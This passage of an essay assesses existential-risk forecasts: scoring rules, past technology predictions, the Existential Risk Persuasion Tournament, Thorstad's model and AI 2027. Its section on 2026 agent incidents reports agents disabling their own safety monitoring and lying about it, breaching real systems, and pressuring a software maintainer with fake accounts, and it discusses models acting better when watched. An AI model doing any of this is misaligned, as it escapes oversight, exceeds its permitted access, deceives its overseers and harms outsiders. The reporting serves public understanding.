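That is still more questions than anyone is likely to answer, but only about 800 of them, those on events with a true chance below 1%, would affect the result. A tournament could concentrate on those. But for a forecaster who never gave a probability below 1 in 10,000, the total number of questions would be about 800 million. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about the smallest risks but too pessimistic about probabilities near 1%.

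Their political argument is stronger. When a government restricts what people may do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, it owes those people a reason they could accept. An expert estimate, whether 10% or 0.01%, isn't such a reason unless the experts can explain it.

A reader's comment below the essay exposes a weakness in it. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this later. They also place the burden of proof on people who want to limit freedom. That is a respectable view about liberty, but it won't persuade someone who believes that AI companies are endangering everyone else without permission.

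Carlsmith gives the best reason for using numbers, which is that people bet on the future by what they do, even if they refuse to forecast it. A government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were low. But ministers could take account of the risk without putting 5% into a cost-benefit calculation, by comparing policies at 0.1%, 1% and 10% and looking for one that does well at all three. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and their critic wants policies that would also help if it were high. These demands are compatible, and neither requires settling on a figure.

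### What counts as a catastrophe

Some disagreements that seem to be about probability are about which outcomes would be bad. Cremer and Kemp were working at FHI and CSER when they wrote their critique, *Democratising Risk* (2021). They trace the field's most influential definitions to a combination of transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism (the view that the best world is the one with the largest sum of well-being). They point out that Bostrom's definition puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

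Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) uses a more neutral definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and leaves people to decide later what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can measure threats to something undefined. The definition leaves unclear how much of the potential must be lost, and how permanently. Ord's best-known estimate is a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, but the media often report it as the chance of extinction.

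*Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone in every environment where people live and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A permanent dictatorship would do neither, but it could count towards Ord's 1 in 6 estimate of existential risk.

Authors can reduce this problem by separating the value judgement from the forecast, as Carlsmith does in his sixth premise. Without that premise, his original figures give a 5.4% chance that AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and readers can decide how bad that would be. The superforecasters thought such disempowerment had only a 40% chance of being an existential catastrophe. If Carlsmith had used their figure, his total would have been about 2%, even though he expected the same events.

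Cremer and Kemp also object to how the field ranks dangers. Scientists know a lot about climate change, so they can rule out many of the ways in which it might kill everyone. They know much less about future AI, so an author is free to imagine a complete route to extinction. The danger with less evidence can then look worse. This is a good reason to distrust rankings that compare a measured risk with an imagined one. It doesn't show that AI is the smaller risk, because people who know little about future AI may also miss real dangers.

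They concede that studying unprecedented events will always involve speculation, and that almost everyone would want to avoid some futures, such as a nuclear winter. Their objection is therefore weak against the survival bound and the accelerator calculations, which concern the end of the human species or of the Earth, but much stronger against a survey that asks about "disempowerment". They recommend studying the probability of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of the far future, which would at least let readers compare estimates.

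### Before quoting a probability

- Check the event and the period. Cremer and Kemp themselves quote the survival bound of 1 in 14,000 next to figures for a whole century, without saying that it is a yearly rate. Over a century it is about 1 in 140.
- Find the original source. Several authors cite a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani for an estimate of existential risk, but he never published it, and Beard and colleagues could find no copy online.
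- If the number came from a poll, find out who chose the respondents, and whether people who thought the subject foolish had any reason to take part.
- Change the inputs. Move each premise by 0.1, or multiply a rate by ten, and see whether the conclusion survives.
- Be suspicious of anything below one in a million or above 99%. The author should have several independent arguments, and should say how likely they are to fail together.
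- Ask what you would do differently if the true figure were ten times smaller. If the answer is nothing, there is no need to settle the exact number first.

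## Scoring the forecasts that have come due

The futurists at RAND and Hudson, and the institutes that followed them, made many forecasts whose dates have passed. Readers can check how these turned out, which they can't yet do with a probability for 2100. The main difficulty is that few forecasters wrote down anything specific enough for a stranger to mark right or wrong.

### What a fair score needs

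A forecast can be scored fairly only if it gives a date, a probability, and an event that independent observers would agree had or had not happened. Even careful forecasters struggle to define the event. On the website Long Bets, Martin Rees predicted that by 2020 bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, and he later bet on it against Steven Pinker. The prediction specifies a date and a number of casualties, but whether it came true depends on whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, which scientists still dispute.

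Once there is a probability, the Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes that an event has probability p but announces q should expect a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

This is lowest when q equals p, so she can only hurt herself by exaggerating or hedging.

The Brier score barely distinguishes one very small probability from another, which matters in this field. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 in 100 chance scores 0.98, and one who gave it 1 in a million scores almost exactly 1. A logarithmic score penalizes each forecaster by the negative natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so these two would receive penalties of 4.6 and 13.8.

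A score also means little without a simple baseline to compare it with. In a place where it rains on one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every morning, regardless of conditions, will average 0.09, so a forecaster who scores 0.09 there has shown no skill.

The scorer has to choose the forecasts before knowing which ones came true. If 100 people each guess five coin tosses, about three will get all five right, and an admirer can pick them out afterwards. In 2014 the press celebrated the accuracy of predictions Isaac Asimov had made fifty years earlier, but Kott and Perconti knew of nobody who had measured their accuracy (*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, 2018).

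Organisers of forecasting tournaments avoid most of these problems by writing narrow questions, such as whether a country will enter a recession within a year. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) warns that such clear-cut questions leave out the messiness of real decisions. Superforecasters, about 1.5% of a group of volunteers, earned their title on questions like these.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

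In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" before the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002), eight experts independently graded each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). About 45% of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or better, which the paper counted as accurate. Widespread use of computers in business was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation lasting months was among the worst.

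Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to arrive, and calls them hugely overconfident. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45% arrived, their Brier score was

0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45.

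Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser considers, but doubts, a more generous interpretation in which the forecasters thought each innovation had a good chance of happening, perhaps as low as 65%. They would then have scored 0.29, which is still worse than saying 50% every time.

Muehlhauser is less sure whether 45% is a poor result in itself. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same innovations, so there are no rival forecasts to compare it with. Some forecasts were also worded too vaguely to grade, and the panel disagreed most about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". These problems make it hard to say how well Kahn and Wiener could predict the future, but they don't justify the pair's confidence.

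Accuracy varied widely between fields. According to Kott and Perconti, about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, while no other field had much more than half right. The economist John Kay points out that nobody lights cities with artificial moons or lives in undersea colonies. He argues that anyone who projected the trends of 1966 forward would have expected too much change almost everywhere except in electronics. An optimist who expected rapid change in every field would have got the same pattern, by being right wherever change was rapid. The high score in computing therefore doesn't show that the Hudson Institute understood computers particularly well.

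Other studies of long-range technology forecasts are scarce, and their results vary widely. In a 2013 study summarised by Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the period it looked ahead, so a 20-year forecast could be off by up to six years. Forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38–39% of the time. Longer ones succeeded only 14% of the time, although they had more room for error.

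A study of mental health care did better. In 1981 researchers predicted that nine developments would happen within 30 years and nine others would not, and they got 13 of the 18 right. Coin tosses would get at least 13 right about one time in 20.

Kott and Perconti's own study is the most encouraging. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about what military technology would exist by 2020, and ten senior US Army scientists judged them. Kott and Perconti rate the overall accuracy as "quite high". As in Albright's study, accuracy differed sharply between technologies that handle information and those with physical effects.

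Kott and Perconti's scoring rules were generous, though. They left out statements too vague to judge, gave partial credit, and counted a technology as available if any country had it in experimental use. They also rewrote claims such as "X may be possible if research goes well" as "X will be available". This could have lowered the forecasters' scores, but its main effect is to hide how confident they were. One of the five sources was a novel, and Kott and Perconti remark on its "uncanny accuracy". They also didn't compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as a list of whatever armies were already developing in 1995. Such a list might have done well, because military systems often take twenty years to build.

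### The Limits to Growth against the data

*The Limits to Growth* is harder to score because it offered several scenarios without giving them probabilities. Gaya Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model with real data on ten variables, including population, industrial output, food and pollution. In the first scenario the world carried on as usual, and in the second it did so with twice the natural resources. The third assumed very rapid technical progress, and the fourth assumed that people deliberately limited growth.

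The data best fitted two scenarios, one with business as usual and doubled resources and the other with rapid technical progress, and fitted the scenario of deliberate restraint worst. Growth stops within about a decade of Herrington's study in both of the best-fitting scenarios, but only the one with doubled resources ends in collapse. Vice nevertheless reported that society was on schedule to collapse.

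Herrington's result is much weaker evidence, because the scenarios run close together until about 2020 and a good fit up to then can't show which one the world is following. The modellers also updated their work in 2004, when they already had three decades of data, so the comparison tests only about 15 years of forecasts. Simply extending the 2004 trends might have matched the data equally well. The comparison does show that the model has not failed yet, which some of its early critics would not have expected.

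### When AI would arrive, and whose jobs it would take

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala of the institute now called MIRI examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, they reported that more than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they wrote, and that experts' predictions looked no different from those of amateurs.

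The finding about experts came from Armstrong and Sotala misreading a column that showed how each person had arrived at a prediction. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies such forecasts, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. They agreed with her correction, which was possible only because the data were public. AI Impacts later sorted the predictors itself and found that people working specifically on human-level AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. They may know more, or people who expect a technology soon may be more likely to work on it.

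The pattern of predicting AI 15 to 25 years ahead survived the correction, and people often quote it as proof that AI is always twenty years away. It counts against the early predictors. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. But a forecast made in 2012 using the same rule of thumb would give 2027 to 2037, and in December 2026 that range no longer looks foolish. Someone who always says "twenty years" will eventually be right if such AI ever arrives, so neither the old failures nor a future success would show much about the reasoning behind the forecasts.

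Many readers mistook Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 47% figure for a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, with help from machine learning researchers. They then trained a statistical model on descriptions of those jobs and applied it to 702 occupations. About 47% of American workers were in occupations that the model rated more than 70% likely to be automatable, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs would disappear.

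In 2016 Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, writing for the OECD, put the share of American jobs at high risk of automation at only 9%. They looked at the tasks that individual workers did instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike. American payrolls grew by about 20 million jobs between 2013 and 2024, so anyone who expected nearly half of all jobs to vanish quickly was wrong.

Ranking occupations by risk may still have been useful. In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, Georgieff and Milanez (2021) used a later OECD measure of risk and data from 21 countries, and found that employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones from 2012 to 2019. However, Frey and Osborne's own ranking could become less accurate. Their model gave the job of application software developer about a 4% chance of being automatable, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading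 AI laboratories.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament came closer than any of these to meeting the conditions for a fair score. It had 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists, typically from universities, laboratories and think tanks.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first answered the questions alone, then debated them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with a specialist team, and everyone debated and revised their answers again.

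According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Nobody could collect a prize for predicting extinction correctly, so participants could instead win money for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030, for persuasive arguments, and for guessing what other participants would say about the longer-range questions. The people who were best at guessing others' answers also gave lower estimates of risk. But superforecasters are a small circle who have often discussed forecasts together, so they had an advantage in guessing one another's answers.

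The medians for 2100 were far apart. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the specialists are those who work on that danger.

| By 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war in percentage points. As a ratio, though, they disagreed about extinction from nuclear war almost as much as about extinction from AI. People who gave a high figure for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others. Much of the gap therefore seems to reflect a general difference in pessimism, and perhaps less of it is about AI than people assume.

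Hardly any participants changed sides in four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

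Some participants have a more mundane explanation. They had dozens of questions to answer and mostly argued in comment threads, where one participant often waited more than a week for a reply. Another, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability. He also didn't notice anyone in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning.

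The specialists were not a representative sample of their professions. About 42% had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

The organisers also found that the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction was either 5% or 1 in 15 million, depending on whether they asked for a percentage or for odds and on which examples they gave. An employee of the institute expected wording to have a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. But even a thousandth of the effect on the public would be a factor of 750, far larger than the gap between the two groups.

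### The first 38 answers

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, counting each part of a question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes on three standard tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

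| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad question had a yes-or-no answer, so its Brier scores are easy to work out:

Specialists: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835

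Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955

Both scores are very poor, since a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The specialists scored only slightly better, but they gave the outcome 8.6 ÷ 2.3 = 3.7 times as much probability. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally about AI should therefore now favour the specialists by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1, which is too high because the outcomes had a common cause: AI improved faster than either group expected.

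The specialists did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the specialists had forecast 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. As with Kahn and Wiener, general optimism about technology would produce this pattern of successes in computing and failures elsewhere. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

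Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the extended trend. The forecasters easily beat a sample of educated members of the public.

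Several AI systems got a perfect 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, and AI agents have also settled open questions that mathematicians were working on. The objection in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* is therefore out of date. It argues that the systems earned gold in 2025 by solving easy and medium problems, which AI could already do, and that they failed the one hard problem, which was exceptionally hard.

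The tournament's participants stopped revising their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. By December 2026 the best models often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the tournament's dates for AI are now a historical record of what participants expected in 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up those results with the institute, gives median dates of 2060 from the superforecasters and 2046 from the specialists for an AI that could pass a two-hour Turing test and three other trials.

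### One year ahead

A later survey shows how much easier forecasting is over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025. Most were fairly new to AI, half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
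|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

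A forecast of no change would have been badly wrong on every test of AI ability. The FrontierMath forecast was very accurate, though some respondents answered after a new OpenAI model had raised the best score to 24%. Respondents were less accurate about AI's effects on the world. They underestimated revenue by almost half, even though they probably expected more from AI than nearly anyone else, and they overestimated public worry.

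They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping people make biological and similar weapons. All three ratings went up, so the average Brier score is

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3 = 0.26,

about the same as a shrug. Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category during the year. When a company decides the outcome, forecasters have to predict its paperwork as well as its technology.

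People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the forecasts that have come due as those who expected them later, so the survey gives no reason to trust either group's date more.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Some of the institutes' oldest warnings concern how AI would behave, and the first substantial evidence about them from outside laboratories appeared in 2026. It came from cases involving agents, which are AI models that use computers to carry out tasks by themselves.

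By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. In two others, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI told reporters it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

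Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

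The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model attacked just as often, even though it often said such an attack would be harmful when testers asked it about this separately.

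This is close to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned about. They argued that a machine might pursue a goal in ways its makers would hate, even if it understood what they wanted. People who dismissed this as science fiction were wrong to think it couldn't happen.

The warnings are harder to score. Most came without dates or probabilities, and picking them out while ignoring the grey goo that worried some of the same people would be hindsight. The incidents also do not show how common such behaviour is. Nineteen cases would be far more alarming in a thousand agent runs than in a billion, and the count would leave out any that nobody noticed or disclosed.

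The evidence is less clear for another of Bostrom's warnings. He argued that a dangerous AI might behave well while it was weak and turn on people only once it was strong enough to win, which he called the treacherous turn. The models in Anthropic's four incidents behaved badly while they were still easy to stop, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide it. But the UK institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less and more often said that they were being tested. Either better training or a tendency to behave well when they think somebody is watching would explain the drop in attacks.

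These incidents don't test the forecasts of extinction. None involved a system that people could not switch off, and none caused anywhere near the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. They could still reasonably raise someone's estimate. Suppose such incidents are twice as likely in a world where AI will later cause extinction as in one where it won't. The tournament's specialists should then move from 3% to 5.8%, and its superforecasters from 0.38% to 0.76%, so the two groups would still disagree by nearly the same factor. The factor of two is invented, and a sceptic who thinks that careless new software always causes accidents could choose a number close to one.

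### From two years to eighty

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the more accurate participants in its tournament gave higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks, and found correlations close to zero. The results therefore don't show whether people who were right about 2024 are also the ones to trust about 2100. This could partly reflect a weak test, since there were only 38 questions and the groups' scores were so close that luck could easily have reordered them.

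A more basic obstacle is that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed about 45 shorter-run indicators when the institute compared their forecasts. Where both sides give the same answer, the outcome can't show which side is right. They disagree about whether powerful AI would later escape human control and whether anything could then kill nearly everyone. Someone could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about these later questions.

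How far ahead anyone can forecast also depends on the subject. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) contrasts Philip Tetlock's view that geopolitical forecasts stop being useful after about five years with Moore's law, which described the progress of computer chips for nearly fifty years. Chips were predictable because they improved steadily. Extinction has no such trend to extend, and forecasters who barely matched a trend line over two years have not shown that they can forecast extinction over eighty years without one.

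Waiting will not help much either. As Astral Codex Ten points out, survival until 2100 would hardly tell the two groups apart. If a reader starts with equal trust in the 3% and the 0.38%, and AI has not killed everyone by then, her trust in the lower figure should rise only to

0.9962 ÷ (0.9962 + 0.97) = 50.7%.

The Forecasting Research Institute has been looking for questions that will be settled early and whose answers ought to change people's minds. In its 2023 collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for events due by 2030 that would change their estimates most. The institute also questions a standing panel repeatedly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the institute repeated a question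 about AI's effect on society by 2040, which it had first asked in the summer of 2025. Comparing the answers over time will at least show who revises an estimate when events count against it.

The tournament's next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists 9%, but Hadshar shows that only five of those specialists answered.

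## Three publications judged from start to finish

Readers more often need to decide how far to trust one publication than to judge a whole field. The three below are a philosophy paper, a forecast written as a story, and an experiment. Each goes through the same checks in the same order: the question, the author and funder, the reviewers, the method and result, the critics, and what the authors did about mistakes.

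### A theory: what reducing extinction risk is worth

Many people who work on existential risk think that the danger this century is high, say 20%, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable because so many future lives depend on it. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argued that the first belief undermines the second, although they seem to support each other. This is mainly a question of logic, so it needs no experiment. But part of it depends on whether the danger will fall in later centuries, which nobody can test yet.

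Thorstad wrote the paper at GPI, which took money from Open Philanthropy, but the funding is a poor explanation for his conclusion because it went against that funder's priorities. He granted his opponents' ethical views, including the view that more happy lives make a better world, and took the basic model from Toby Ord, one of the people he was criticising. This counts against any suspicion that, as a known sceptic, he chose convenient assumptions. The paper came out first as a GPI working paper and then in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, where an anonymous referee suggested one of its clearest examples.

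The model has three assumptions. Each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. The risk of extinction is the same in every century, r. Nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

At a risk of 20% the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

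Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of extinction this century falls by f × r. Surviving this century is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v ÷ r. The cut is therefore worth

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

The risk r cancels out because a higher r means there is more danger to remove but proportionally less future to save. With r = 0.2 and f = 0.1, this century's risk falls from 20% to 18%, and the value of the future rises from 0.80 × 5v = 4.0v to 0.82 × 5v = 4.1v. If the risk is 0.2% instead, the same proportional cut raises the value from 499.0v to 499.1v, which is also a gain of 0.1v.

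Whether 0.1v is a small amount depends on what people can achieve. If a century contains ten billion lives, a 10% cut is worth a billion of them. But a project that cuts the risk by a trillionth is worth a hundredth of one life, and a donor could easily do more good than that by helping a poor family. The contrast with Bostrom's sum is even greater. On his premises, lowering the chance of extinction by 10^−20 was worth 10^30 lives. With a constant risk of 20%, it is worth

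10^−20 × 5 × 10^10 = 5 × 10^−10 lives,

or less than a billionth of one person's life. Nearly all of the value in Bostrom's sum came from assuming that humanity would last.

*High risk, low reward* also tests more generous assumptions. The table shows what a 10% cut in risk is worth under each of them.

| Assumption | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.2% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Every century has the same value | 0.1v | 0.1v |
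| The same, but the cut lasts for ever | 0.56v | 56v |
| The tenth century is worth 10 times the first | 0.5v | 50v |
| The tenth century is worth 100 times the first | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| The tenth century is worth 1,000 times the first | 60.5v | 75 million v |

Growth makes the cut in risk more valuable, but it adds far more value on optimists' assumptions than on pessimists'. Someone who believes both that risk is high today and that reducing it is enormously valuable needs a different assumption, which Thorstad calls the time of perils. The assumption is that risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries.

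Call the number of dangerous centuries N and the later risk s. Reducing the danger now pays off if humanity also survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, and the safe future that follows is worth v(1 − s) ÷ s. The main part of the value is then

f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s) ÷ s.

For a 10% cut in a risk of 20%, the totals are:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 50 |
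|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The referee's example explains the right-hand column. A person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend should do a great deal to survive it, because a long life may follow. A person who faces the same daily risk all year will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might as well enjoy the time she has. (The penultimate draft gives 160 centuries as the value for two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%. Its own table and formula give 16. The slip doesn't affect the argument.)

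Thorstad then considers three reasons to expect a time of perils. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that a united world would have only twenty times as much reason to care about the risk as a country with 5% of the world's people has now. Even if the risk fell by the same factor, from 20% to 1%, the cut would be worth only 1.6v.

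Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in another GPI working paper that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. In his model, the danger comes from consumption. Thorstad objects that most pessimists blame new technology instead, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, people who can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it.

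Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks this century at 1 in 10,000, out of a total risk of 1 in 6, so nearly all the danger would remain. Rendall (2024) challenged this part of the argument in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, but he shared the underlying worry that "in the long run we're stuffed" unless humanity finds "a real game-changer".

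The biggest gap is the paper's treatment of AI. Some people expect advanced AI to end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single agent that can manage every other risk. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because it would take too long to answer. That is reasonable in one paper, but many pessimists think AI is both the largest risk and the most likely way out, so he has not yet answered the version of the time of perils hypothesis that they are most likely to believe.

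Another reply is that nobody should be confident either way. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. This matters more than it might seem. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the danger will last two centuries and then fall to 0.01%, and a 99% chance that it will never fall. A 10% cut is then worth

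0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 160v ≈ 1.7v,

which is 17 times the value in the simple model. To keep the value low, a sceptic has to show that a time of perils is very unlikely, whereas Thorstad shows only that the usual arguments for it are weak.

The algebra is correct, and anyone can check it in an afternoon. The paper proves that a high risk today is not by itself a reason to think reducing it is astronomically valuable. A donor can't use the paper to work out how valuable reducing the risk is, because that depends on N and s, which nobody knows.

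### A scenario: AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. Whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The story's key event is the arrival of a "superhuman coder" in early 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every research engineer it employs, using 5% of its computing power in total.

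Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the project with Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy and has worked with MIRI, according to DIGIT. The project is a nonprofit funded by donations. *AI Futures Project*, a wiki page, lists $80,000 from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. That sum is too small to explain much, although a forecast of rapid progress fits both Tallinn's investments and his worries. The authors' backgrounds probably matter more, because Kokotajlo had expected very fast progress for years.

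Hundreds of people commented on drafts of the story. Hardly any of them looked at the model behind the date, according to one of the authors, who guessed that the model had received about 5% as much effort as the story. The team asked a few professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch to review the model, but mainly wanted their estimates of the inputs. None of them raised the faults that a critic found two months later.

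#### How the model works

The simpler of the model's two methods extends a trend that METR had measured in AIs' time horizons. An AI's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the AI can complete at a given success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic started in March 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and assumed that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half of work, while Lifland thought it would need ten years.

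They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Each gave a probability of 40–45% to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On this curve, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

The choice changes the dates a good deal:

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | Late 2028 | August 2027 |
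| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16.3 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |

The full model then moved the dates earlier, because AI would speed up AI research, and added a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough. It repeated the calculation many times with inputs drawn from wide ranges.

The other method began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR designed. The forecasters estimated when AI would score as well as the best people on it. They then added time for each remaining gap between those tasks and real work, such as handling huge codebases or working without automatic feedback. Most of these added times were guesses based on little data. For working without feedback, Jurkovic's middle estimate was 3 months and FutureSearch's was 18 months.

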